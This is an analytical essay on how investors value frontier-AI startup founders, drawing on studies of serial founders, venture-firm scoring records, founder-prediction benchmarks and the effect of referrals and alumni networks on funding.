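Most of these descriptions come from companies and their backers, who choose the most flattering facts. They are useful evidence of what founders and investors consider impressive, but poor evidence of what makes a company succeed, because founders with the same credentials who failed to raise money rarely publish an announcement.

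### Two companies with little else to judge

Emulate shows how much investors may be willing to pay for a team. Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball founded the British company in August 2026 after working on world models at Google DeepMind. A world model is an AI system that learns to predict how the physical world behaves, so it is useful for training robots and creating games. Parker-Holder was one of the principal researchers on Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D environments from a written description.

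By mid-September, Emulate was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. The venture firms Index Ventures and Lightspeed were expected to lead the round. The *Financial Times* put the company's value before the new money at $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that it was seeking a valuation of $3 billion. At those valuations, $700 million would buy about 16% or 19% of the company, respectively.

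Emulate was only about a month old, so nearly all of the proposed valuation of $3 billion or more must have reflected the founders and their plan. At the higher valuation, the company would have to become worth about $44 billion for investors to make ten times their money, and even more once later rounds diluted their stake. Genie 3 is evidence that the founders can build such models, but much weaker evidence that they can build a business of that size.

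Miles Wang's background is less closely related to his startup's reported work. Wang left Harvard to join OpenAI in March 2024 and worked on its reinforcement-learning team, which trains models by rewarding good results. According to The Next Web's *An OpenAI researcher is leaving to build a $2bn AI drug startup*, he was in talks in July 2026 to raise about $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, with Lightspeed again discussing whether to lead. The company had no name and no product. It was thought to be developing AI to find new uses for existing drugs and drugs that had failed in trials. Wang disputed both the figures and the description of the company but did not correct them.

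He did co-author a biology study in which OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested changes to a method for copying DNA and people carried out the experiments. OpenAI reported that the method became 79 times as efficient, but the work did not produce a drug. The Next Web points out that clinical trials take about a decade and fail more than 90% of the time. Reusing an approved drug avoids some of the early safety work, but the company still has to show that the drug treats the new disease. Experience training AI models is weak evidence that somebody can do that.

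Neither financing appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026, so the amounts are what investors were reportedly considering and may differ from what anyone eventually paid. Several companies with comparable founders have announced completed investments.

| Company | Founders' or team's record | Amount and valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate | World models at Google DeepMind, including Genie 3 | Up to $700 million at $3 billion or $3.7 billion before the new money | In talks, September 2026 |
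| Wang's unnamed company | Reinforcement learning and biology at OpenAI | About $200 million at $2 billion, disputed by Wang | In talks, July 2026 |
| Warp Sciences | Head of science at OpenAI | $215 million at $865 million | Announced October 2026 |
| Embo | Dreamer, VideoGPT and Diffusion Forcing | $110 million | Announced November 2026 |

Embo and Emulate both work on world models, and both teams have well-known research behind them, yet the sum reported for Emulate is more than six times as large. The reported valuation of Wang's company is more than twice that of Weil's, though Weil held a far more senior post. These comparisons suggest that pedigree alone does not determine the price. They don't show that investors made a mistake, because the companies have different plans and need different amounts of money.

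### The case for the team as an asset

The argument that investors are buying the team is probably stronger in frontier AI than it was for the start-ups on AngelList. Few organisations can afford to train very large models, so few people have practised doing it. Embo reports that members of its team developed the infrastructure to train models across 70,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI companies use. Someone who has kept a system that size running has already learned from failures that a newcomer would have to pay for. If one bad training run costs $20 million, an engineer who prevents two saves the company $40 million.

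Researchers may also know about methods that their former employers never published, including approaches that failed. A founder who knows that a promising idea has already failed can spend her investors' money on something else. The value of this knowledge is hard to estimate because laboratories keep it secret and founders have good reason not to advertise it. Trade-secret law lets founders take their general skill to a new company, but not confidential code or methods. Some of what they know may also be out of date within a year because the field changes so quickly.

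Founders also help with recruitment, because a well-known researcher can attract people who would ignore an offer from a stranger. Several colleagues were expected to follow Wang out of OpenAI. They would add to the company's skills, and an investor could also learn something from their decision, since they had worked with him and were willing to give up good jobs. The investor would learn less if the reported valuation was their main reason for joining.

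Finally, a good team may survive the failure of its first idea, so an investor may reasonably prefer people who could recognise that failure early and try something else.

This argument is complicated by a study that Bernstein and colleagues cite, in which Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans until they went public. The companies mostly stayed in the same line of business, but many of their managers were replaced. Founders may therefore matter most at the beginning, before a company has products and procedures that other people can take over. But the sample includes only companies that went public, so it cannot show how many others failed because their founders left too early or because they kept an idea they should have abandoned.

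### How much credit belongs to one employee

The case for paying so much for a team is weakest when it infers a founder's ability from the success of the laboratory where she worked. A successful model depends on many researchers and engineers and on the laboratory's chips, data and software, and a founder leaves most of these behind when she starts a company.

Suppose 100 people worked on a famous model and can truthfully tell investors so, but only five were essential to it. An investor who meets one of the 100 at random has a 5% chance of meeting an essential contributor. Essential contributors may be more likely to start companies, because they have more confidence and better offers. If 30% of them do so, compared with 10% of the others, the laboratory will produce an average of 1.5 founders who were essential and 9.5 who weren't. The chance that a particular founder was essential is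 then about 14%.

These numbers are invented, and a founder can build a good company without having been essential to a famous model. But the numbers show why an investor needs to find out what a person actually did. "Principal researcher on Genie 3" is more informative than "formerly of Google DeepMind", and a former colleague may be able to explain which decisions the researcher made and which problems she solved. Wang's publicly listed work establishes that he took part in a study with an impressive result, but an outsider can't tell from it how much of the result was due to him, his co-authors or the model they were using.

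Investors can reduce this problem by backing several people who have already worked together. If three people from the same project join the new company, the investor doesn't need to know exactly how to divide the credit among them. The investor still needs to know whether those three solved the hardest parts of the project, and how well they will work without the computing power and colleagues they had before.

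## How well a founder's record predicts success

An investor who pays a high price for a team assumes its members can repeat what they did before. Economists have tested this most thoroughly on serial founders, people who start another company after their first, because researchers can look up how both companies turned out.

### Founders who have started a company before

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital by 2000. The researchers counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Founders with an earlier success had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 22% for founders whose earlier company had failed and 21% for first-time founders. These estimates account for differences in industry, location, year and stage of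 development. "Failed" means only that the company had not gone public or filed to do so, so some of those founders may have sold at a profit. The results were similar when the researchers also counted sales above $50 million as successes.

*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), a summary of the same research, gives lower figures of 20% for previously failed founders and 18% for first-time founders. On the published figures, an earlier success multiplies the odds of another by about 1.6, but seven out of ten previously successful founders still did not succeed again.

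Having run a company that failed seems to help a founder very little. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because it includes only people who raised venture capital a second time. Gompers and colleagues suspect that the worst founders could not raise it again, and that some of the best were too rich or too busy to start another company.

A founder's record also affected how much the investor's experience mattered. The table compares companies backed by less experienced firms (25th percentile) with those backed by more experienced firms (75th percentile).

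| Founders' record | Success rate with a less experienced firm | Success rate with a more experienced firm |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Earlier company failed | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Earlier company succeeded | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Experienced firms did much better than less experienced ones with founders who had no previous success, either because they chose better or because they helped more. They had almost no advantage with previously successful founders. Anyone can see that a founder has taken a company public, so an investor needs no special skill to find her. A researcher who leaves an AI laboratory to start her first company has no such record, so the investor's own judgement or help seems to matter more.

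### Skill, timing and reputation

Previously successful founders may do better because they are skilled, but they may also have been lucky with their timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues therefore used the success rate of other companies from the same industry and year to estimate how much of each serial founder's first result was due to timing. They attributed the rest to management, a category that also includes the quality of the idea and ordinary luck.

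Timing and management predicted the second company's success about equally well. Founders at the 75th percentile for timing had a 30.5% chance of succeeding the second time, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For management, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%.

The researchers regard timing as a skill because founders who chose a good industry and year for one company tended to do so again, but their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The association shrank by about three quarters when they controlled for the year of the second company, and it was no longer statistically significant when they also controlled for its industry. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so a founder who stayed in a booming industry could seem to have timed the market well twice without predicting anything. Investors have the same difficulty judging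 the timing of someone who sold an AI company during the current boom.

A good reputation can also make success more likely. Founders with good timing in their first company outperformed others in the same industry and year with their second. Gompers and colleagues suggest that engineers and customers were more willing to commit to a founder who had succeeded before. If so, even a founder whose first success was pure luck gains an advantage. Personal wealth is a less likely explanation, because rich founders could have used their own money at first and raised venture capital later, but serial founders raised it when their companies were about a year younger than average.

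After adjusting for stage, industry and other differences, the researchers found that investors did not pay more for companies with previously successful founders, even though those companies were more likely to succeed. That seems unlikely to hold for famous founders in frontier AI today, given the reported valuation of more than $3 billion for the month-old company Emulate.

Investors judge most AI researchers who start companies on where they have worked, which is a different kind of record. Gompers and colleagues cite a study by Chatterji of medical device companies, in which founders who had worked at prominent companies tended to get higher valuations, faster funding and faster product approval. Product approval is the better evidence because a regulator decides it, while valuations and funding partly reflect what investors already believe about such founders.

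### What one firm's scores predicted

Studies of funded companies cannot show whether investors chose well, because they leave out the companies that investors rejected. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) avoids this problem by using the internal records of one Chicago venture firm. The firm considered 8,815 young companies between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 in depth and invested in 114. It specialised in very early investments in the American Midwest, mainly in business software, consumer products, digital health and financial technology.

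The firm scored each of the 366 companies on four factors:

- **Team** covered the founders' skills, passion and experience, as well as their advisers.
- **Market** covered size, growth and competition.
- **Product** covered quality, value to customers, how hard it was to copy and how customers had responded.
- **Exit** covered existing investors, partnerships and the chance that another company would buy the start-up.

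Jang and Kaplan then looked up how the companies had fared by March 2024. The following figures exclude companies the firm rejected for being in the wrong region.

| Firm's decision | Companies | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million | Failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without scoring | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Scored and turned down | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
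| Scored and backed | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

The firm's choices were informative at both stages. Its cheques averaged only about $110,000, so they explain little of the difference in money raised. Jang and Kaplan also doubt that the firm's help explains much, because the firm offered little operational advice.

The individual scores predicted different outcomes. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million, but once the researchers allowed for the other scores, it did not predict raising $10 million or more, or survival. Higher product scores predicted raising at least $10 million and at least $25 million, and were associated with a lower risk of failure. In some of the analyses, market scores predicted raising at least $50 million, but only about ten of the scored companies raised that much.

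Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm probably gave the team too much weight. The companies it backed had clearly higher team scores than those it turned down, but most of its profits were likely to come from companies that later raised large sums, and team scores did not predict which companies would do so. They also point out that the first million dollars comes from investors who care about founders, so a good team may predict early funding simply because those investors like good teams.

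The firm's decisions provide only mixed support for this conclusion. Team scores predicted which companies it backed, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Jang and Kaplan controlled for industry, timing and the other scores. Product and exit scores still predicted its decisions. The firm may therefore have relied on the team less than the simple averages suggest.

Product and market scores worked best together. Companies in the top two fifths on both were slightly more likely to raise large sums than the companies the firm backed. Adding a high team score did not improve the chance of large funding, although it was associated with better survival. Investors should be cautious about using this as a rule, because Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations on the same companies and have not tested the best one on other companies.

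The data are also limited because all the scores come from one firm, and another firm might be better at judging people or worse at judging products. The firm also scored only companies that had passed an initial screen, so the study cannot show how companies with very weak teams would have done. This problem is less serious because the firm rarely gave the team as its main reason for rejecting a company at that first stage. Jang and Kaplan cite an earlier study by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf in which another successful firm's scores did not predict the results of its investments at all.

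The lesson is even harder to apply to frontier AI. A generalist investor can try a piece of business software and call its customers. A company that plans to spend two years on research has no customers to call, and the investor may be unable to judge its plan. If he guesses at a product score and gives it more weight, he could easily do worse than if he had relied on the team.

### Founders whom investors choose too often

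Evidence from France suggests investors overvalue some parts of a founder's background even when those parts do predict success. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used official surveys and tax records covering 121,936 new companies, most of which never raised venture capital. They trained a model to predict a company's revenue five years after founding, using companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on 37,353 companies founded in 2010.

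Investors' choices overlapped considerably with the model's predictions. When Lyonnet and Stern ranked the 2010 companies by their predicted chance of being sold or going public, the typical venture-backed company ranked above 83% of them. But investors backed some companies that the model predicted would do badly, and passed over others that it correctly predicted would do well.

The researchers looked for what investors were overvaluing by comparing each characteristic's effect on the chance of getting funded with its effect on the company's predicted chance of success. Graduates of France's elite schools received venture capital about three times as often as their companies' prospects justified, founders based in Paris twice as often, and men 1.4 times as often. All three groups did succeed more often on average, but investors overestimated the difference.

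Lyonnet and Stern's explanation is that investors see many elite-school graduates among the most successful founders and so overestimate how likely such a graduate is to succeed.

Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of venture-backed companies with the worst predicted performance would have raised investors' average return multiple by 40%. Investing only in the top 1% of all companies would have raised it by nearly 200%, or by 50% if investors had kept to the industries and places they already favoured. These figures are rough because the researchers had to infer returns from revenue and assumed that investors would get the same terms from every company. Some founders may also not have wanted venture capital, and the best companies would have become more expensive if every investor had used the model.

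Five-year revenue is also a poor measure of a company that spends its first years on research. The French results are good evidence that investors can overvalue an elite education, but they don't show how much investors overvalue a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### What a career history can predict

Researchers have also tested whether AI models can pick successful founders from their career histories. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark VCBench from 9,000 profiles of American founders, most of whom started their companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's degrees, the ranking of her universities, her previous jobs and any earlier companies she sold or took public. It includes only information from before she started the company in question. To stop models from recognising people, the researchers removed the names of founders, employers and universities, and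 replaced exact dates with rough lengths of time.

The task is to pick the founders whose companies became outliers. In the dataset, 810 founders (9%) succeeded, compared with about 1.9% among real start-ups. The dataset has a higher share because at 1.9% there would be so few successes that the test results would vary too much by chance.

VCBench scores a method on two quantities. Precision is the share of the selected founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that the method selected. The benchmark combines them in a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

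F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select every founder | 9.0% | 100% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |

Most of DeepSeek-V3's choices were right, but it selected so few founders that it scored barely higher than a method that selects everybody. In one of the six test groups, each with 1,500 founders, it selected nobody. A fund that wants only a handful of companies might still prefer it to GPT-4o.

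Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o did better than leading venture firms. The founders it selected succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the dataset, whereas companies backed by top-tier firms succeed 2.9 times as often as the average start-up. The researchers warn that such multiples may not carry over from the dataset, where 9% of founders succeeded, to ordinary start-ups, where 1.9% do. Using odds avoids this problem and makes GPT-4o look slightly better. Its precision corresponds to a likelihood ratio of just over 4, so about 7.4% of its picks among ordinary start-ups would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the top firms.

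The comparison is still unfair to human investors in one respect, because a venture firm can invest only in founders who meet with it and accept its money, while GPT-4o could choose anyone on the list. The dataset also makes the task easier than real investing because it includes only big successes and clear failures. A company that sold for $100 million fits neither definition, but investors have to decide whether to back companies like that too.

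*When Career Data Runs Out* examines how much information the profiles contain. Its author turned the career histories into 28 measures, such as the seniority of earlier jobs and how closely a degree matched the new company's field, and ran more than 120 experiments. The final model scored 28.1% on the half of the profiles that the benchmark's organisers keep private. It found 73 of the 405 successful founders and wrongly selected 151 others.

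Most of the useful information came from whether the founder had previously sold a company or taken one public. A rule that selected exactly the founders who had done so scored 28.9% on a group of 900, while the model with all 28 measures scored 30.3% on the same group. Founders with one such exit succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for those with none. The paper also gives a 60% success rate for founders with two exits, but its other figures imply that this was three founders out of five.

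84% of the successful founders had no earlier exit, and the model could hardly distinguish them from founders who failed. Knowing that a founder had attended an elite university did not help much. A rule that selected founders with a science or engineering degree from a top-ten university looked promising at first, but it picked too many unsuccessful founders in biotechnology and investment, where such degrees are common.

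The paper's conclusion that its model has nearly reached the limit of what career data can reveal is too strong, since the method in *Policy Induction* has scored 34.0% on the same benchmark. *From Ideas to Actions* reports that the top score in September 2026 was 36.6%, by a system trained specifically for the task, and that GPT-4o was still the best of the general-purpose models listed, at 25.7%. The listed models are now old and newer ones may do better, though no model can recover facts that the profiles leave out.

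Investors in frontier AI care most about those missing facts. Without employers' names or a list of publications, the profile of someone who led a famous AI project could look the same as that of a colleague who contributed very little. VCBench shows that an ordinary CV is a weak guide to success, but it cannot test whether a particular research achievement is a better one.

### Why a good prediction can be misleading

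Many studies define success as raising money, which makes it hard to tell whether a founder's record predicts good companies or just ones that are popular with investors. Emulate, for example, would count as a success in VCBench as soon as it completed the $700 million round it was reportedly discussing. *PHBench* (2026) likewise uses product-launch data to predict which companies will raise a Series A round. If investors fund founders for their pedigree and researchers count the funding as success, pedigree will predict success even if it has no effect on the business.

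Money raised is a reasonable substitute for profit on average, but it can miss the most profitable investments. In the Chicago firm's portfolio, companies that raised at least $10 million were worth an average of 4.1 times what the firm had invested, compared with 2.5 times for the rest. Yet one company that raised less than $1 million sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. Without it, the average for the rest would have been about 1.4 times. Under Jang and Kaplan's funding thresholds, that company would count as one of the least successful.

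How a study defines success also changes which signals appear to matter. *What Matters Most?* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 studies that used machine learning to predict start-up success. Basic facts about the company, such as its age and location, were the strongest group of predictors for a sale or public offering, while the company's funding history was the strongest for further funding. Overall, facts about the founders ranked fifth of eight groups, and facts about the product and technology ranked last.

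That ranking is weak evidence that technology is unimportant. Jafari and colleagues' scoring method favors groups with many measured features, and the product group's score is based on only one. Databases record a company's location and funding but rarely whether its technology works, so researchers have had few chances to test technology as a predictor. Jafari and colleagues warn that a predictor's importance may depend on how easily researchers can get the data.

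Historical data can also contain clues that nobody had at the time. Successful companies leave more complete records, and their founders have more reason to update their online profiles. The toolchain in *From Ideas to Actions* evaluates old business ideas partly from descriptions on companies' current websites, which may reflect what the companies later became. Its developers remove obvious hints but acknowledge that they cannot recreate exactly what an investor would have known.

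Language models create a further problem because they may already have information about how a company turned out. Chen and colleagues asked models to name 300 successful founders from their career histories. With names removed but employers and universities visible, a model with web search identified 77% of them. After full anonymisation it still identified 15%, while a model without web access identified about 1%. In another test, GPT-4o's precision was 46% on the less disguised profiles and 29% on the anonymised ones. The less disguised profiles also contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues think recognition explains most of the difference.

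*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports similar evidence from the stock market. Part of a language model's apparent skill at predicting share prices from news headlines came from having memorised events in its training data. The signs of memorisation disappeared for news published after the training data ended. Famous AI researchers would be especially hard to disguise, because a model can probably identify them from a brief description of their work.

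The most convincing test is to make predictions about companies whose results nobody knows yet. *YC Bench* (2026) does this with companies in the start-up programme Y Combinator, and measures their progress after about three months instead of waiting seven to ten years. But its measure combines early signs of demand with visibility on the web, neither of which guarantees a valuable company. Testing on fresh companies also matters in historical studies. *DIALECTIC* (2026) reports that its system of several AI agents for evaluating start-ups outperformed human investors on one set of companies but only matched their precision on the final test set.

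### Companies founded by well-known AI researchers

A large profit from investing in companies founded by former researchers at leading AI laboratories would reveal very little about whether the next such company will succeed. The usual examples from 2021 to 2024 are Anthropic, Adept, Inflection, Character.AI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence. An investor who had bought shares in all six could have made a fortune from the best one alone.

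Six companies are too few for a reliable estimate of the success rate. If three of the six counted as successes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 88%. At least one success would be unsurprising under very different success rates. It would happen 37% of the time if each company had a 7.5% chance of success, and 74% of the time if each had a 20% chance.

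The six are also famous partly because they raised large sums or attracted attention later. Researchers from the same laboratories may have started other companies that closed quietly. A fair test would begin with a list of everyone who left a particular laboratory to start a company in a given year, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

Deciding which companies had succeeded would also be difficult. The oldest of the six are about five years old, while Chen and colleagues allow eight years before they classify a company as a failure. A high valuation in a private round shows what investors expect. A larger company may also hire a start-up's staff and license its technology, which can return investors' money even though the original plan has failed.

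Finally, a fair test needs a comparison group of similar companies that raised about as much money but whose founders had not worked at a famous laboratory. There may be few such companies, because investors give the largest sums to founders with the strongest records. Without this group, nobody can tell whether the laboratory's former researchers succeeded because of what they knew or because they could afford more chips and staff than their competitors.

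## What a referral tells an investor, and whom it leaves out

An investor who wants to know what a founder contributed to a famous model can ask someone who worked with her, often the same person who introduced her to the investor. Venture firms find a large share of their deals through such referrals, which can give an investor facts that no CV contains. But relying on referrals means that a founder's chance of getting a meeting depends partly on whom she knows.

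### How an introduction carries information

Suppose an engineer who spent three years at an AI laboratory introduces an investor to a former colleague who is now a founder. The engineer saw whether the founder caught mistakes in her own results and whether other people came to her for help. An investor can learn little of this in an hour's interview, and the founder can prepare for an interview.

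The engineer also knows which problems were hard, so her recommendation is a technical opinion, though a very short one. A generalist who had watched the same three years might have been most impressed by whoever gave the clearest presentations.

The investor still has to decide whether to believe her, and her reputation helps. Suppose she values the founder's gratitude at 1 and expects to lose 5 in credibility if the founder turns out to be a waste of the investor's time. She will make the introduction only if she puts the chance of that below 20%, so the investor learns something from the introduction itself. This is a form of Spence's condition, because she expects to lose more by vouching for a weak founder than for a strong one. If she stood to gain more than 5 from the introduction, she could recommend anybody and still come out ahead.

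Because a referrer risks her reputation, a referral protects the investor better against incompetent founders than against failed companies. He finds out within a week if a founder cannot explain their own work, but he may wait ten years to learn whether the company was worth backing, and most good start-ups fail anyway. He can hardly blame the referrer for a failure, so she has little reason to hold back a capable founder whose market is too small. Even a careful referrer is probably better at identifying competent people than outliers.

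Some introductions are worth much less. A referrer who already owns shares in the company gains from a new investor's money whether or not the company is good. He may know more about it than any other outsider, but he has a reason to leave out the bad parts. Another investor may be returning a favour or hoping for a better introduction later. A researcher may be planning to join the start-up. Other referrers pass on someone else's opinion, which adds nothing if the investor has already heard it.

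An investor can learn much of this by asking whether the referrer has a stake in the company and how many other founders she has introduced this year. If she introduces every former colleague who asks, the referral shows him only that she and the founder worked together.

### What a missing referral means

Some founders arrive without a referral because the people who could have given one decided not to. Others don't know anyone who knows the investor, so their lack of a referral isn't evidence about their ability either way.

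In the earlier illustrative example, a referral from former colleagues raised a founder's chance of building an outlier from 7.5% to about 20%. If all the founders in that example have colleagues who know the investor, a founder without a referral has only about a 6% chance. A founder with the same pedigree but no link to the investor still has a 7.5% chance.

An investor who treats every missing referral as a bad sign therefore underrates outsiders, but only slightly. Outsiders lose much more from how he spends his time. If he can fill his calendar with founders who have a 20% chance, he won't meet one with a 7.5% chance, however accurately he estimates it. So an investor who doesn't favor his friends can still shut out nearly everyone he has no connection to. Evidence that referred founders do better is compatible with outsiders having hardly any chance of funding.

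### Ties and public reputation

In *Network Ties, Reputation, and the Financing of New Ventures*, Shane and Cable (2002) tested whether investors fund people they know because they have better information about them or because they feel obliged to. They did fieldwork with 50 high-technology companies and examined the ties between entrepreneurs and 202 seed-stage investors. They counted a tie as direct if the entrepreneur and investor already knew each other, and indirect if they knew someone in common.

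Both kinds of tie made investment more likely, but once a founder's reputation was public, a tie no longer gave her a clear advantage. Shane and Cable conclude that ties work by passing on information. If investors were mainly doing favors for friends, a founder's reputation should have had little effect on the advantage a tie gave her, because an investor's obligation to a friend doesn't depend on what others think of her.

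The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because an investor who knows a founder is also more likely to have heard about her reputation. Some of the apparent effect of reputation may therefore come from the personal tie.

If the result carries over to frontier AI, referrals should matter least for the most famous researchers. A lead researcher on a well-known model can get a meeting without one. An engineer who kept the computing cluster running, and is one of hundreds of names on the paper, has much more to gain from a colleague who can explain what she did.

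### Founders and investors from the same university

Researchers rarely have records of who introduced whom, so many study shared universities instead. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined American venture deals from 2000 to 2020. In about a third, someone on the founding team had attended the same university as a partner at the lead investor. Of the deals involving investors who had attended Harvard, 45% included a founder who had also gone there. The equivalent figure for MIT was 20%.

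Some of these matches would happen anyway, because a few universities produce many founders and many investors. To account for this, the researchers compared each deal with others the investor could plausibly have made. For example, True Ventures led a 2010 seed round for Duo Security, an information technology company in Michigan. Two other Michigan technology companies, GamerSaloon and Local Orbit, raised seed rounds from other investors that year, so the researchers treated them as deals True Ventures could have made but didn't.

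On this comparison, a shared university raised the chance of a deal by 0.22 percentage points, from an average of about 2%. That increase of roughly a tenth is much smaller than the share of deals with a university link suggests. The effect almost doubled when the founder and investor had overlapped at the university, and it came largely from pairs who had attended the same school within it, especially the same MBA programme. It was weaker for founders from the most selective universities, which suggests, like Shane and Cable's result, that connections matter more when a founder's public credentials are less impressive.

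A founder and a partner from the same university might also share something else, such as an interest in the same kind of company. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore studied what happened when partners left. They matched each firm that lost a partner with similar firms in the same state, then measured how the firm's yearly chance of backing a founder from the departed partner's university changed.

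| Why the partner left | Change in yearly chance of backing a founder from the partner's university |
|---|---|
| All departures | −2.8 points |
| Died, retired or left venture capital | −3.7 points |
| Died or retired | −7.9 points |
| Joined or founded another venture firm | −2.5 points |

The overall fall equaled 68% of the average chance and lasted at least three years. Before the departures, the firms had followed the same trend as their matches. The results for deaths and retirements are the most convincing, because a decline in founders from the partner's university is unlikely to have caused those departures, but there were few such cases. Hiring a partner had the opposite effect, an increase of 7.2 points, although firms had begun to invest more in founders from the new partner's university before he arrived.

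The departures had a much larger proportional effect than one would expect from the first comparison. This is probably because a partner's connections bring companies to the firm's attention and also affect which ones it chooses. After the partner leaves, his colleagues may never hear of the companies those connections would have brought in.

The companies with a university link also did better. Within the same investor's portfolio, they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to go public, against an average of 7.4%. They were also more likely to be sold to another company, though that result was weaker. Investors may have chosen these companies better or helped them more. Companies whose connected partner left after the investment did not do significantly worse, which is some evidence that the advantage came from the original choice. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that connections give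 investors better information, and that favouritism is not the main explanation.

The same result could have other causes. Investors put about 18% more money into companies with a university link, or roughly $3 million more on an average deal, and the extra money may have helped those companies go public. A founder who meets her first investor through an alumni network can also find customers and later investors through it, even after one partner leaves. The study does not report what the investors earned.

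University links between investors and founders were more than twice as common when the founder came from a university that favours the children of its graduates in admissions. At those universities, 20% of students are the first in their family to attend college, compared with 30% elsewhere, and average family income is about $103,000, compared with $80,000. Yet companies from the two groups of universities went public at nearly the same rate. The researchers read this as evidence that the networks carry useful information without favouritism. For founders, the pattern looks less benign, because students from poorer families start with fewer of these contacts even if no investor is biased against them.

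### Scoring alone and scoring together

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) came to a less flattering conclusion about shared backgrounds in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. They obtained the internal records of an American venture firm's accelerator, a short programme that gives start-ups money and training in exchange for shares. Between 2017 and 2019, the firm received 9,068 applications and accepted 120 companies. It typically paid $150,000 to $200,000 for 3% to 7% of each company.

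Each judge at the firm first read the same written material about the applicants and scored them from 0 to 100, without talking to colleagues or seeing their scores. The best applicants then had two rounds of interviews, in which the judges questioned the founders together, discussed them, and then each gave a new score. The researchers could therefore compare how the same judge rated the same company alone and after a group discussion.

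Judges working alone scored companies 8% to 11% higher when a founder shared their gender, ethnicity or university. On the median score of 53, that is four to six points, which could easily decide whether a borderline applicant got an interview. Fitzgerald and Ray did not find a comparable effect for a shared former employer, perhaps the link AI investors and founders are most likely to have. Facts such as a working prototype or paying users influenced the scores at least four times as much as these similarities did.

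Similarity mattered mainly when the company had no revenue or when all its founders were starting their first company. A new AI laboratory founded by researchers usually fits both descriptions.

The effect disappeared in the group interviews, even among judges who had earlier scored the same company alone, so a change of judges does not explain the disappearance. Judges who shared a trait with the founder were also more likely than their colleagues to lower a high first score.

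Fitzgerald and Ray argue that the solo scores reflected bias. The judges had not yet met the founders, so they could not have learned anything private from a founder who went to the same university. Any real insight should also have still shown in the scores after the interview. And the scores of judges who resembled a founder predicted the company's later performance less accurately than the scores of judges who didn't. This last finding is the most telling because it also counts against the possibility that judges understood degrees from their own universities better than their colleagues did, which should have made their scores more accurate.

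The judges' written comments fit this account. When judges worked alone, those who shared a trait with a founder said less about their reasons, and when they did explain a score, they wrote more about the founding team. After the group interviews, their comments resembled the other judges'.

The evidence that groups choose better companies is weaker. The researchers compared 94 companies that the firm accepted based on group scores with 88 that it rejected but would have accepted based on solo scores. The accepted companies failed less often, raised more money and reached higher valuations, but only they had received the firm's money and twelve weeks of training. The judges had also met the founders before giving their group scores, and this may have improved their choices as much as the discussion did.

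Fitzgerald and Ray also compared choosing companies by average score with choosing those that had one very enthusiastic judge. Choosing by average score led to fewer failures, but there was some evidence that a single enthusiastic judge was better at finding the rare company with an exceptional result. The extra companies these judges chose did well without the training, which strengthens that evidence. A firm that requires its partners to agree may therefore reduce personal bias but miss some exceptional companies.

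### Founders who write without an introduction

Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, measured how investors respond to founders who approach them without an introduction. In late 2018 they sent about 80,000 emails from 50 invented start-ups to more than 28,000 investors, of whom 30% worked at venture firms and the rest were angels. They matched each pitch to the investor's interests and randomly chose the sender's name to suggest a man or a woman, and an Asian or a white founder.

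Investors replied to 6.5% of the emails and expressed interest in 4.3%, most often by asking for the slide deck. Investors replied to 14% of the emails for the best tenth of the pitches, and those at venture firms replied to 18% of them. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that spam filters blocked about a quarter of the messages, which would put the rate of interest among delivered emails closer to 6%. They suggest that a founder with a promising company and a good email could expect interest from 10% or more of investors.

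Women received 9% more interested replies than men with identical pitches, and founders with Asian names received 6% more than those with white names. Both differences are less than half a percentage point in absolute terms, but they run against the expectation that investors discard pitch emails from women. The results do not cover Black founders, because the researchers decided not to test names associated with Black Americans, partly because they doubted that investors would recognise them as such.

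The experiment offers outsiders only limited encouragement. Every sender claimed to be a graduate student at a prestigious American university, because investors had told the researchers this would bring more replies. The pitches were also unusually good, since professional investors had reviewed them and the researchers had dropped the weak ones. An unknown engineer with an average email would probably do worse. The researchers never answered the replies, so nobody knows how many would have led to a meeting or an investment.

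The emails also predate ChatGPT, so a well-written pitch may impress investors less now.

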